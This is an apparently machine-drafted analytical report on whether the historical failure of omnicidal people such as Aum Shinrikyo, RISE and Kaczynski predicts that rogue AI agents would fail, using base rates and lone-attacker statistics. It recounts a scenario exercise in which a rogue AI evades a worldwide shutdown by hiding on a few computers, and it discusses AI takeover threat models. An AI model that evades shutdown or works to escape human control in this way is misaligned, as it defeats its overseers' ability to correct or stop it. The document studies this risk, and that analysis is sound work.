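# Does the failure of rogue humans to end civilization predict anything about AI?

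## What is the argument, and who has made it?

Many people who work on artificial intelligence think that a future AI system could kill everyone or permanently destroy civilization. One reply is that billions of people have lived, some of them wanted to destroy the world, and none succeeded, so an AI system with the same wish would probably fail too. The reply has no settled name or standard statement. It appears in blog posts, book reviews and forum debates, often in a single sentence, and the people who use it tend to leave one of its steps unstated.

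In this report, an AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps towards a goal, with little human direction. A rogue agent is a person, group or AI system that pursues seriously harmful ends against the will of the institutions around it, so a terrorist cell and a runaway AI program both count. Ending civilization means causing human extinction, or a global collapse from which recovery is doubtful. Omnicidal people want to kill everyone, or nearly everyone.

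In full, the argument runs like this:

1. A very large number of people have lived, all of them with general intelligence of the human kind.
2. Some of them wanted to end civilization.
3. None of them did it.
4. AI agents resemble those people in the respects that decide whether such an attempt succeeds.
5. So AI agents that want to end civilization will probably fail.

The first three premises are about history, and few people would dispute them, though it is hard to say how many people the second covers. Nearly all the disagreement is about the fourth. Someone who accepts all of the history but rejects the fourth premise has no reason, from this argument, to expect anything in particular of AI.

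The fifth line can also be read as either of two conclusions. The strong one is that no AI agent will succeed, however able such agents become and however many there are. The weak one is that an agent of about human ability, acting alone, is unlikely to succeed. The weak conclusion is easy to mistake for the strong one but does not imply it, even if AI ability never rises above the human level. If each attempt has a chance *p* of success and there are *n* independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is one in a million, a million attempts give a 63 percent chance of at least one success.

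People often seem to rely on the weak conclusion without defending it. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a post from the newsletter The Real AI, complains that researchers treat an AI that lies or steals in 1 percent of cases as fairly good news, as if a few rogue systems were tolerable, and that nobody has argued for this satisfactorily. Its author had taken part in a scenario exercise in Washington in which the players caught an AI going rogue and unplugged all the servers worldwide. They still lost, because locking things down took months and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. They had also switched off every AI that might have fought it. The exercise is evidence only of what the players found plausible. But the post also argues that the fate of a lone rogue superintelligence depends on what it is up against, which is a fair objection to both conclusions,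 since neither mentions the opposition.

### The versions people have defended

The most developed account of why lone destroyers fail comes from the technology writer Kevin Kelly. In 2012 he posted *Myth of the Lone Villain* on his blog, The Technium, and he later updated it for AI. Kelly disputes the film villain who builds a doomsday machine by himself. He argues that killing on a vast scale is complicated, and that complicated technology needs many people. One person struggles to keep even three computers and a network running. A scientist making a lethal virus would have to keep testing it without killing himself or his family, which Kelly thinks is beyond anyone working alone. The villain must therefore recruit, but the more people a weapon needs, he says, the more resistance there will be to using it, and the harder it becomes to find the money and the talent.

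This explanation is more useful than a count of failures because it gives a cause, and we can ask whether that cause would also apply to a different kind of attacker. The first half seems to me less obvious than it sounds, because one person can now buy so much ready-made, and the second half is weaker still.

Large groups do cooperate in killing when their members expect their own side to gain. Kelly himself mentions the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs with 130,000 employees, and governments have rarely lacked soldiers. Resistance should be strongest against an omnicidal plan, which would kill the helpers too.

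Kelly, though, discusses AI only as a tool that people use. He allows that cheap superhuman AI might replace the hundreds of helpers a lone villain would otherwise need, and answers briefly that society will have the same AI for its defence. He never discusses an AI that is itself the villain, so he offers the first three premises and a mechanism, but not the fourth premise. He also proposes a "theorem" that one individual's power to kill has not increased over time. This is a numerical claim, and it could be false even if the argument from cooperation is sound.

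Arguments for AI doom often start from the space of possible minds, much of which would be hostile to us. The forum writer titotal, a computational physicist, replies that this space also contains countless minds that could not take over the world, including those of eight billion human beings. Titotal also offers something close to the missing fourth premise, arguing that if all complex software, people and animals share a property, we should expect a general AI to share it too unless we have a very good reason not to. Titotal applies this to mental flaws, which would trip up an AI attempting something as far outside its training as taking over the world.

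There are eight billion people and none of them rules the world, which shows that general intelligence is not enough for world domination. It is weaker evidence that an attempt would fail, because almost none of them have tried. Each person also lives among billions of others with similar abilities, so the comparison is useful for predicting what happens with an agent roughly level with its rivals, but tells us very little about one far ahead of them. Humans collectively are far ahead of other species, and they do run the planet.

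Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, comes closest to stating the whole inference in one sentence. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), Grace (2022) calls it "prima facie unlikely" that a superhuman AI would rapidly destroy the world, "since no other entity has ever done that". This presumption favours something like the strong conclusion, but she spends little time on it. Her longer argument supports the weak one. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who may struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average American of this century who can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's power comes from the society around him. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann, one of the great mathematicians of the twentieth century, working on it. Grace reckons that anyone who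 expects an AI slightly smarter than a person to outdo such a project is off by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

Grace acknowledges that this reasoning has limits. She writes that AI systems with a combined capability slightly greater than one von Neumann's probably could not take over the world, but that systems as capable as a million present-day civilizations probably could. Total AI labour therefore matters as much as the intelligence of any one system. She concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern.

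The journalist Timothy B. Lee also distinguishes intelligence from power. His article *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, in the newsletter Understanding AI, reviews *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would kill us all. Lee accepts that AI may well surpass human intelligence but denies that this would make it powerful enough to kill everyone. He points out that Enrico Fermi, Leo Szilard and Alan Turing helped the Allies win a world war, yet none of them gained much political power, because only governments could mobilize the resources needed to put their ideas into practice. He argues that a rogue AI would likewise start with a "massive material disadvantage". The example of the three scientists is weaker than it looks, since none of them was trying to seize power.

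The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel makes a similar argument in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026), which traces power to the authority and trust that get large numbers of people to collaborate. Richard Trevithick, for example, invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, while Britain, which had many such inventors, built an empire. But Patel grants that a digital mind could have a politician's skills and drives, and he expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways. His doubt is about a single AI that outthinks the world. One reader replied that thousands of near-identical copies of a model could act as a collective of their own.

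Kelly, Grace, Lee and Patel all argue from a general view about power, that individuals have little of it and groups have a lot. None of them relies much on the history of people who tried to end the world and failed. For them, the fourth premise is essentially that an AI agent would need others' cooperation about as much as a human does.

### Base rates and comparable cases

Other writers start from base rates, or how often an outcome has occurred among past cases of the same kind. In *How big are risks from non-state actors?* (2022), Rose Hadshar calculated several for terrorism, using the Global Terrorism Database for 2010 to 2019. There were about 10,600 attacks a year worldwide, or one for every 700,000 people. In Western countries, the rate was closer to one for every 3 million.

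Which of these we should use for a future attacker depends on the reference class, the set of past cases we choose as comparable. That choice can matter more than every other part of the estimate. Hadshar found 57 attacks a year per million self-described Northern Irish nationalists and 0.01 per million active environmentalists in the United States. She warns that the groups are not directly comparable, and that most attacks kill nobody, so attacks intended to kill everyone must be far rarer than any of her figures. A bad reference class can also make an unfounded conclusion look rigorous. For example, cars and factory machines kill a small fraction of humanity each year, and a statistician who classed advanced AI with them could use their record to conclude that it is harmless.

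Ideally, the members of a reference class are exchangeable with the new case, meaning that nothing we know about them makes one more likely than another to have the outcome. Two sealed tickets from the same lottery are exchangeable until we hold one up to the light and read a winning number through the paper. The fourth premise is in effect that rogue people and rogue AI agents are exchangeable, or nearly so, when it comes to ending civilization. Many differences between them don't affect that claim. For example, it doesn't matter that an AI agent runs on silicon unless the silicon changes what the agent can do. But an ability to run as many copies at once does matter, because it bears directly on the need for helpers.

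Vasco Grilo has made the most detailed estimates of the risk from humans. In *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* (2024), Grilo reports fitting 111 types of probability distribution to deaths in past wars and terrorist attacks, as a share of world population, and getting "astronomically low" annual probabilities that either would cause human extinction. A further analysis used conflict data going back to 1400. All of these deaths came from human conflicts, so applying the estimates to AI agents requires assuming that humans and AI agents are exchangeable, and fitting curves to human data cannot test that assumption.

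### Four factors

Hadshar split the danger into two questions, how many actors will be capable of mass harm and how many will be willing. A slightly finer division makes it possible to say what the human record leaves open:

expected successes = number of agents × share with the motive × share of those who get the means and try × chance that an attempt succeeds

Each share is a fraction of the agents left after the previous step, so the formula does not assume that motive and ability are unrelated. History contains zero successes, which is unsurprising whenever the product is well below one, and very different factors can give the same small product. Every number in the table is invented, and each row describes a possible history of ten billion people.

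| Why nobody succeeded | Share with the motive | Share of those who get the means and try | Attempts | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly anyone wanted to | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 10 | 1 | 1 in 10 | 0.1 |
| Hardly anyone had the means | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 0.2 | 1 in 2 | 0.1 |
| The task is very hard | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 |

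In all three histories the chance of seeing no success is about 90 percent, so we cannot tell from civilization's survival alone which one we live in. But the three histories imply very different risks from AI agents. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are a million AI agents, that one in a thousand has the motive, and that one in ten of those gets the means and tries, which makes a hundred attempts. If the chance of success per attempt is the same as it was for people, the expected number of successes is 10 in the first history, 50 in the second and 0.01 in the third. Civilization can end only once, so the first two figures mean near-certain disaster. The third means a risk of about 1 percent.

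The weak conclusion concerns only the last factor, for one agent of about human ability. The strong conclusion requires the whole product to stay tiny for every AI agent anyone ever builds. Whether the human record supports either conclusion depends on which factors carry over from people to AI, and on which factor kept the human total at zero. Historians can help identify the factor that kept the total at zero, because some people who wanted the world to end left a record of what they tried.

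## Who has tried to end civilization, and why did they fail?

The most ambitious known attempt was by Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group that began in the mid-1980s as a yoga studio in Tokyo. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, first predicted an apocalypse that he and his followers could avert. He later taught that it was inevitable and that only they would survive, and finally that they should hasten it. In *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Bleek traces this last change to 1990, when the group spent millions of dollars on a parliamentary election and won hardly any votes.

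By 1995 Aum had about 10,000 members in Japan, some two dozen properties there, and offices in three other countries. Its leaders spent millions of dollars on weapons programmes. They bought land in Australia hoping to find uranium for a nuclear bomb, and several members went to Serbia to study the inventor Nikola Tesla's writings on earthquake machines. *Historical Trends Related to Bioterrorism* (Tucker, 1999) counts at least ten attempts by Aum to spread biological agents, and none is known to have harmed anyone. But members did kill people with sarin, a nerve agent, which they released in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995. *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) reports that the subway attack killed thirteen people and injured thousands. The police then arrested Asahara and other leaders, and the programmes ended.

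Aum is the standard example of a group that tried to end the world, but it doesn't quite fit. Asahara wanted to set off an apocalyptic war and expected to emerge from it as a new Christ. According to Tucker, the group also wanted to take over the Japanese government, get rid of rivals and halt an unfavourable court ruling.

Allen Schwandner and Steven Pera, who founded a tiny Chicago group called RISE, had a more clearly murderous aim and far fewer resources. They were college students, aged 19 and 18. According to a case study quoted in Koerner's *The Rise and Fall of R.I.S.E* (2013), they started the group in November 1971, and Schwandner wrote a six-page manifesto arguing that the only way to save the environment was to wipe out the human race, except for a select few who would live in harmony with nature. He had eight couples in mind. The two planned to spread disease, and Tucker records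 that their target shrank from the whole world to five states around Chicago.

Police arrested both men on 18 January 1972, about two months after the founding. A hospital had already ordered one of them off its premises for trying to obtain chemicals without permission, according to *Poison plot alleged*, an N.Z. Press Association wire report from the following day. Chicago's water commissioner told reporters that there had been "no overt act". The pair skipped bail and reached Cuba, reportedly by hijacking a plane. Petaque and Braden (1978), in *Chicagoan Killed in Cuba Jail?*, relay an account from deported hijackers that a prison director there beat Schwandner to death. Pera, who had been accused of plotting to kill most of the world's population, came home in 1975 and got five years' probation.

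Ted Kaczynski, the American mathematician known as the Unabomber, wanted to bring down industrial civilization. He was a lone actor, an attacker who plans and acts without a group's direction or material help. Between 1978 and 1995 he mailed or planted bombs that killed three people. *Agential Risks* (Torres, 2016) points out that he did not want to die or to kill everyone else, and that he did not expect the bombs themselves to achieve his larger aim. The FBI arrested him in 1996, after his brother recognized the ideas in a manifesto that Kaczynski had pressed newspapers to print.

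In the most recent case, Guy Edward Bartkus, aged 25, detonated a car bomb at a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, on 17 May 2025. The US Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* describes his belief that nobody should be born without consenting to it and that non-existence is best. GNET (2025), a research network on extremism, identifies this as efilism, a fringe doctrine that favours the end of all sentient life, and says that nobody had previously linked efilism to ideological violence. Nobody stopped Bartkus, who wrecked the clinic and injured several people but killed only himself. Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz (2025), in *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs*, report that no embryos were damaged and that prosecutors charged a second man, whom Bartkus had met in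 online forums for people opposed to procreation, with supplying him with the chemicals.

### What such people want

Torres complained in 2016 that scholars of existential risk had studied dangerous technologies closely but had hardly looked at the people who might use them. Even if everyone on Earth had a doomsday button, on Torres's analysis the only people who would press it to cause extinction would be both omnicidal and suicidal, in the sense of placing no value on surviving the catastrophe. Very few people are both. Most terrorists want to change the world for somebody's benefit. In a shorter article, *Who would destroy the world?* (2016), Torres gives the example of the Irish Republican Army, which could hardly have reclaimed Northern Ireland by annihilating humanity.

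Torres sorts the agents who might nevertheless destroy the world into five types:

- idiosyncratic actors, such as school shooters, whose private grievance might one day extend to everybody
- ecoterrorists
- religious terrorists, above all those who believe in an imminent apocalypse
- rogue states
- superintelligent AI

Governments rarely want to die with their subjects, so states are on the list mainly because one might permanently cripple civilization by conquering it. Superintelligent AI is on the list because it would pursue its own goals, which makes it an agent as well as a tool. But it fits the test badly, because it could kill every human without dying itself. Torres also thinks it more likely to destroy us because we were in the way of some other goal than because it wanted us dead. So although the scarcity of people who are both suicidal and omnicidal helps explain why so few have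 tried to end civilization, we can infer little from it about how many AI agents would act in ways that kill everyone.

In 2016 Torres knew of no notable group that had wanted both to die and to kill everyone else. In 1997, 39 members of Heaven's Gate, an American UFO cult, killed themselves but attacked nobody else. Aum's leaders and the founders of RISE were ready to kill on a vast scale but meant to survive. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (Torres, 2023) classifies such people by goal: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilization, triggering global violence or an apocalyptic war, and causing extinction. RISE wanted the first, Kaczynski the second and Aum the third. Bartkus's beliefs come closest to the fourth, though bombing one clinic could not have caused extinction.

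Kallenborn and Ackerman, who study terrorism, identified three ideologies that could plausibly unite a whole group behind ending civilization. Cathartic utopians, such as Aum, believe that a corrupt world must be destroyed before a better one can replace it. Extreme environmentalists want to remove humanity, or at least its civilization, so that the rest of nature can flourish. Strong negative utilitarians hold that morality is about minimizing suffering, which seems to imply that painlessly killing everyone would be a kindness. As of 2023, they had not seen any violent group or individual adopt this third view as an explicit platform. Bartkus came close to doing so two years later, so we should not assume that every motive has already appeared.

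They also describe three pathways to disaster. In an existential attack, terrorists cause the catastrophe themselves, either with their own weapon or by provoking or tricking states into using theirs. An existential spoiler is an attack on humanity's protection against another danger, such as sabotage of a space mission to deflect an asteroid. Systemic harm is an accidental consequence of terrorism. For example, an attack might lead governments to restrict research that they later need in a pandemic, or to send an AI without its safeguards after the terrorists.

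Each pathway is difficult for a different reason. An existential attack takes far more skill and resources than a typical terrorist organization has. A spoiler may take little more than guns and explosives, but it works only if a catastrophe is already coming and nobody has time to repair the damage. Systemic harm depends on a long chain of other people's decisions. In 2023, Kallenborn and Ackerman rated the chance that terrorists will cause such a disaster in the near to medium term as "extremely low," but they named AI among the advances that could lower the barriers considerably.

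### Why they failed

The most basic reason is that hardly anyone wants to end civilization. Kallenborn and Ackerman think it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's eight billion people want to exterminate humanity, but that is still a tiny share. Ackerman told Stone (2023), in *Assessing The Risks of Existential Terrorism and AI*, that such people definitely exist but that he wouldn't lose sleep over them at the moment. Their number may be growing, since *Killing for Nothing* (Baumgartner, 2025) places the Palm Springs bombing in a trend of attacks inspired by nihilistic ideologies. But most people who commit massacres are angry with somebody in particular and don't need to exterminate humanity.

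The few people who want to end civilization seldom have the skill to do it. RISE, for example, consisted of two teenagers and some prospective recruits. The people who understand the most destructive technologies tend to work for governments, companies and universities, and presumably most of them want the world to continue. Governments with nuclear arsenals have the means but don't want to end civilization. Aum was unusual in having wealth, scientific staff and an apocalyptic leader together, and after the Tokyo attack many people expected imitators. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that several senior public figures and political scientists predicted a mass-casualty attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. No terrorist attack on the scale they feared followed.

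Aum's scientists also lacked practical experience. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), a study directed by former US Navy Secretary Richard Danzig, draws on interviews with former leaders of the cult. At the study's launch, Danzig said that biological work requires "a hands-on feel" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). The cult's lead biologist had trained in a different speciality and lacked this feel. Researchers call it tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people pick up by practising alongside someone who has it and that written instructions convey poorly.

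The same problem held back governments. In *Barriers to bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) studied past weapons programmes, including those of the United States and the Soviet Union, and found that having the right information and expertise did not guarantee success. According to the publisher's summary of her later book, *Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2015), such work is difficult, slow and expensive, and rarely gives the expected results, whatever the investment. Much depended on how well an organization created knowledge and passed it on. Secrecy precautions made this harder by keeping a programme's scientists from learning from one another.

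Bad management compounded Aum's lack of experience. Leaders exaggerated the progress of their projects to please Asahara, so he decided where the money went with poor information about what was working. Bleek judges that the biological programme failed as much through bungling as through the difficulty of the task, and warns that a later group might be less inept. Aum is therefore a poor measure of what 10,000 people and millions of dollars can do, because a competent firm of that size would have noticed much sooner that its product did not work.

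A plot too big for one person also needs helpers, and Kallenborn and Ackerman argue that in most cases they must all share the motive. Kevin Kelly's argument about lone villains relies on the same difficulty. Aum partly avoided this problem. Roughly a dozen people in the inner circle carried out the attacks, while ordinary members staffed the weapons facilities, often without knowing what the facilities were for. The dozen had also committed earlier murders together, which made it hard for any of them to leave. So the cult had to persuade only about twelve people to end the world, rather than 10,000. But with so few people to rely on, senior leaders ended up driving the trucks. An attacker that could copy itself would not have this shortage of trusted staff.

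Helpers can also give a plot away. The arrests in Chicago rested partly on conversations about the plan, and a police informant could explain part of what the letters in RISE stood for. Among the other plots that Tucker examined, FBI informants penetrated an anti-government group in Minnesota, and members of a cult in Oregon turned informant when the cult collapsed. A lone actor has fewer people who might inform on him, but Larry Wayne Harris, a white supremacist who had obtained dangerous bacteria, attracted the police by talking openly about terrorism. Kaczynski kept quiet about his bombs for years, but a relative eventually recognized his ideas in print. The Minnesota, Oregon and Harris plots did not aim at the end of the world, but a plot that large would presumably be at least as hard to keep secret.

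Finally, the police sometimes intervene. They stopped RISE before it did anything. Their record with Aum was much worse, and CNAS quotes the Danzig study's description of their pursuit as "remarkably lax". Even so, they delayed the cult's weapons work by accident. In 1990 officers arrested three of its leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, without knowing that the cult was building a chemical weapons plant on the site. Aum's leaders took the arrests as a sign that a raid was coming and dismantled their weapons facilities. They did not revive the biological programme for two years.

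### How many serious attempts have there been?

Who counts as having seriously tried depends on the standard. A strict one would require that someone wanted most people dead, or civilization gone, and took practical steps towards a means they believed could do it. Only Aum and RISE clearly meet that standard, and even Aum had other motives. Kaczynski did not think his bombs would bring down industrial society, and Bartkus can hardly have thought that wrecking one clinic would end human reproduction.

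A looser standard would count anyone who used or prepared violence for such an aim. That would add Kaczynski, Bartkus and James Lee, who entered the Discovery Channel's building near Washington in 2010 with a gun and explosives. Lee demanded programmes about reversing civilization and wanted people to stop having children. Police snipers killed him after several hours. These three bring the total to five, and a thorough search of the history of violent cults and ecological extremism would probably turn up a few more. A reasonable estimate is two attempts on the strict standard and perhaps five to ten on the loose one, nearly all of them since 1970.

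Both figures could be badly wrong. Some reported plots never happened. Tucker compared seven cases and judged two to be probably apocryphal, one of which went back to a single customs informant. Other plots were never reported, since some people must have given up before anyone noticed, and police may have stopped others without publicity. The true number of strict cases could easily be several times two. Thousands would be harder to believe, because building such a weapon takes money, equipment and usually other people, and at least some of those projects would have come to light.

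It also matters whether we count attackers or attacks. Aum made at least ten biological attacks, but the same few people made the same kinds of mistake each time, so we learn little more from ten failures than we would from two or three.

Almost all of the billions of people who have lived are evidence about how rare the motive is. Only the few who tried are direct evidence about how likely an attempt is to succeed, and there are far too few of them to show by counting alone that the probability is small. Real history looks more like the two invented histories in the table above with one attempt or fewer than like the one with a thousand. But we know more about Aum and RISE than that they failed.

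### Did they lack the means, or did the world stop them?

Attackers can fail because they lack the necessary skill, equipment or organization, or they can have all of these and fail because other people resist. If human attackers failed mostly for the first reason, a more capable agent might succeed. If they failed mostly because of resistance, a more capable agent would still have to overcome it, and the defenders might have become more capable too.

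The known attempts seem to have failed mainly for lack of means. Nobody interfered with Aum's biological attacks while they were happening, and they did no known harm because what the cult released was almost certainly harmless. When neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of its buildings, police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. Kaczynski evaded the FBI for some seventeen years and got no closer to his goal. Bartkus met no opposition. RISE is the exception, because police intervened too early for anyone to know what it could have done. Koerner notes that press accounts treated its founders as incompetent fools, while the case study credits them with material that could at least have done grave damage. Even grave damage to Chicago would have fallen far short of killing most of humanity.

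These two explanations overlap, because resistance can cause a lack of means. Aum avoided ordinary scientific suppliers, apparently because it feared the authorities would trace its purchases, and so had to rely on worse sources. Its leaders also lost time when they thought a raid was coming. The argument of *Barriers to Bioweapons* implies that hiding from the police makes it harder to acquire skill, so some of what looks like incompetence in these groups was a result of hiding. But hiding cannot have been the whole explanation, because the American and Soviet programmes also struggled, even with the backing of a superpower and no police to fear.

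Aum also met resistance that nobody organized. It had no weapon that could destroy the world, so it needed governments to start a war, and they didn't. Kallenborn and Ackerman argue that such plans are unreliable even for a well-prepared attacker, because they depend on political and military leaders responding exactly as the attacker needs. An AI agent would not overcome this obstacle by being better at chemistry than Aum, but it might by being much better at predicting and influencing people.

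Bleek adds that Aum's biological programme had several independent faults, any of which would probably have ruined it, so correcting just one would not have been enough. An agent somewhat more capable than Aum's staff would probably have failed too, which is some support for the weak conclusion about a single AI agent of roughly human ability. The strong conclusion, that no AI agent will ever succeed, would need evidence that the world can stop an attacker who avoids all of those faults. Aum was not such an attacker, and the police who would have had to stop a more competent version of the cult did not test Aum's samples.

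## How much harm has one person or a small group done?

Very few people have tried to end civilization, so we can learn little from their failures about how much damage one attacker could do. The record of terrorists with smaller aims is much fuller, and several researchers have identified those who worked alone.

Researchers define lone actors in slightly different ways. Becker's *Explaining Lone Wolf Target Selection in the United States* (2014) covers 84 American attacks from 1940 to 2012 and counts only people who planned and carried out the violence without collaborators. In HSToday's *Lone-Actor Terrorism*, Mahmut Cengiz and Kutluer Karademir include anyone who has no formal ties to a terrorist organization and takes no orders from one. Guy Edward Bartkus, who allegedly got some of his chemicals from a man he had met online, would count as a lone actor for Cengiz and Karademir but probably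 not for Becker. CNA (2025), an American research organization, instead scored attackers' ties to groups on a scale and found no clean split between loners and members. Becker, Cengiz and Karademir all require an ideological motive, which excludes most mass shootings and the people who have killed the most victims single-handed.

Lone attacks are a small part of terrorism, and most kill nobody. The terrorism researcher Ramón Spaaij found 88 lone attackers in 15 countries between 1968 and 2010. According to Naked Capitalism's *The “Lone Wolf” Terror Trap* (2015), they carried out 198 attacks, or 1.8 percent of the 11,235 incidents on record. The defence website War on the Rocks gives Spaaij's average as 0.62 deaths per lone attack, compared with 1.6 for all terrorist attacks in the same countries. Cengiz and Karademir collected 923 lone attacks in 64 countries from 2010 to 2024. These killed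 about one person on average, and nearly three-quarters killed nobody.

*Lone-Actor Terrorism* (Palombi and Gomis, 2016) examined 72 attacks in Europe from 2000 to 2014, which killed 195 people. Anders Breivik killed 77 of them in Norway in one day in 2011. Another attacker carried six pipe bombs on a busy Stockholm street, but set off only one and killed only himself. Palombi and Gomis conclude that lone attackers are often "grossly incompetent" and that Breivik's patience and discipline were unusual.

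The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026* (2026) reports 5,582 deaths from terrorism worldwide in 2025, 28 percent fewer than the year before, in 2,944 attacks. In Western countries, lone actors carried out 93 percent of the fatal attacks of the past five years. The institute had published the same percentage a year earlier, in Vision of Humanity's *Terrorism spreads as lone wolf attacks dominate the West*. But the West had only 57 of the deaths in 2025, while four organizations, led by Islamic State, caused about 70 percent of the global total. Lone attacks seem to be getting more common. Cengiz and Karademir found a rise after 2015, a peak around 2018 and another increase in 2024.

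Groups ought to be deadlier than lone attackers, because their members can divide up the work. Lawfare's *Wolves Who Are Lonely* attributes the low death tolls of lone attacks partly to the fact that one person has to choose the target, gather the supplies, do the reconnaissance and carry out the attack. But groups are easier to catch. The Institute for Economics & Peace reports that lone actors are three times as likely as groups to carry an attack through, though this comparison seems to rest on jihadist plots in Europe between 1994 and 2021. CSIS's *Adapting to the New Terrorism Landscape 25 Years After 9/11* says lone actors dominate in the United States largely because the police and intelligence services have succeeded against organized plots.

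Phillips (2015), in *Deadlier in the U.S.?*, compared fifteen developed countries and found the same trade-off. Attacks by organizations tend to be far more lethal, but in the United States lone attackers are usually deadlier. Phillips argues this is because American counterterrorism makes organized attacks so hard. A separate American comparison, published on an LSE blog, also found lone actors deadlier, though mostly by small margins. The disadvantage of working alone therefore depends on how good the police are at catching groups. No human attacker has been able to combine a group's division of labour with a loner's secrecy.

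### Kelly's ceiling

In a "theorem" on The Technium, Kevin Kelly claimed that a person working alone can kill several hundred people at most, and that this limit is no higher now than it was 200 or 2,000 years ago. His evidence was what weapons experts told him and Wikipedia's list of rampage killers, on which he found nobody who had killed more than 100 people.

Three cases exceed 100, and none of them was terrorism in the usual sense:

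- On 31 October 1999, EgyptAir Flight 990 crashed into the Atlantic with 217 people aboard. American investigators attributed the crash to the relief first officer's actions at the controls. The Egyptian authorities rejected this and blamed a mechanical fault.
- On 18 February 2003, a man set fire to a subway train in Daegu, South Korea, and 192 people died.
- On 24 March 2015, Andreas Lubitz, the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525, locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the aircraft into the French Alps. All 150 people aboard died, including Lubitz.

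Slower methods have led to similar totals. The English doctor Harold Shipman murdered about 250 of his patients over more than twenty years. There seems to be no confirmed case of one person directly killing a thousand people without the knowing help of others, so Kelly's ceiling is right as a description of what has happened.

His explanation, that powerful technology needs many people who will resist using it for murder, fits these cases less well. The airliner that Lubitz crashed needed thousands of people to build, maintain and schedule it. They put him in charge of it, but none of them had to agree to the killing because none of them knew about it. The number of people on board limited the number of deaths.

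The Daegu arsonist needed only some flammable liquid. Most of the dead were on a second train, which pulled into the station after the fire had started. The death toll depended mainly on the crowd, the materials in the carriages and staff mistakes, and hardly at all on the attacker's skill. Defences can also backfire. Airlines reinforced their cockpit doors after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to keep hijackers out, but the reinforced door on the Germanwings flight also kept out the captain.

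The claim about the trend is much harder to check, and Kelly gives no historical figures for it. He mentions fire, poison and sinking a boat as old ways to kill hundreds, which is plausible, but nobody kept reliable records of lone killers 2,000 years ago. At least one way to kill that many people is recent, since airliners with more than 200 seats have been common only since about 1970. Kelly has some support over a shorter period. War on the Rocks reports that terrorism as a whole became deadlier between 1968 and 2010, while the lone attackers Spaaij studied did not. But that is an average, which can stay flat while the worst attacks get deadlier. I accept the ceiling but consider the trend unproven.

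Even if the trend were flat, it would reflect only the technology people have had so far. In 1850, nobody could have used an airliner to kill 150 people, because airliners didn't exist.

### Deaths per participant

Kelly suspects that deaths per participant also stay low for teams. For 11 September, he divides about 3,000 deaths by 19 hijackers and gets roughly 150 each, close to the number Lubitz killed alone. The figure is much lower if we include al-Qaeda's planners and financiers. For the atomic bombs, he divides 100,000 to 400,000 deaths by the Manhattan Project's 130,000 employees and gets 0.8 to 3 each.

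The arithmetic is correct, but the ratio is the wrong measure for this argument. Most of the Manhattan Project's labour went into making the first bombs possible, and later bombs took far fewer people each. The number of deaths was also low relative to the workforce partly because the United States used only two bombs. The ratio is much higher if we count only the people who delivered the weapon. Twelve men flew on the aircraft that bombed Hiroshima, where at least 70,000 people died, or nearly 6,000 for each member of the crew.

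Either figure is defensible, depending on who counts as a participant. Many of the project's workers did not know what they were making, like the ordinary members of Aum Shinrikyo who staffed its weapons facilities. They never had to consent to the bombing, so counting them exaggerates how many willing people a massacre requires, but leaving them out understates how much work it takes. For predicting what a new attacker could do, it would be more useful to know how much of the work someone has already done and how many people would have to knowingly help with the rest.

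The ratio of deaths to attackers also varies too much to be a law. The Institute for Economics & Peace puts the deaths from Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023 at 1,150. Several thousand attackers took part, so there was less than one death per attacker. Even at a ratio of only one death per participant, a large group can kill an enormous number of people.

### Why averages mislead

The average terrorist attack kills a handful of people, but the average is a poor guide to the worst attacks because attack sizes are heavy-tailed. This means that very large attacks are rare but far more likely than they would be under a bell curve. Adult height follows a bell curve, so no adult is ten times as tall as another. In *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007) ask what would happen if Americans' heights had the same average but followed a heavy-tailed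 distribution. Nearly 60,000 people would be as tall as the tallest man on record, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

Clauset and colleagues studied 9,101 deadly attacks since 1968. The attacks killed about four people on average, and the largest, on New York on 11 September 2001, killed 2,749. (Their database counts that day's attacks on New York, Washington and Pennsylvania separately.) Among attacks that killed at least a dozen people, the sizes followed a power law, in which multiplying the size by a given factor always divides the frequency by the same amount. The frequency of attacks that kill *x* people was roughly proportional to *x*^−2.4. The chance of an attack killing *at least* *x* people was therefore roughly proportional to *x*^−1.4, because adding up the frequencies of all sizes from *x* upwards raises the exponent by one.

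If that is right, the 11 September attack on New York was unlucky but not astonishing. Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, tested this with 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007. They removed the New York attack and drew thousands of random samples from the rest. They then fitted a curve to the large attacks in each sample and used it to calculate the chance that at least one attack in those forty years would kill 2,749 people or more. With power-law curves they got 30 or 35 percent, depending on how they chose the minimum size of a large attack. With two other heavy-tailed curves they got 19 and 11 percent.

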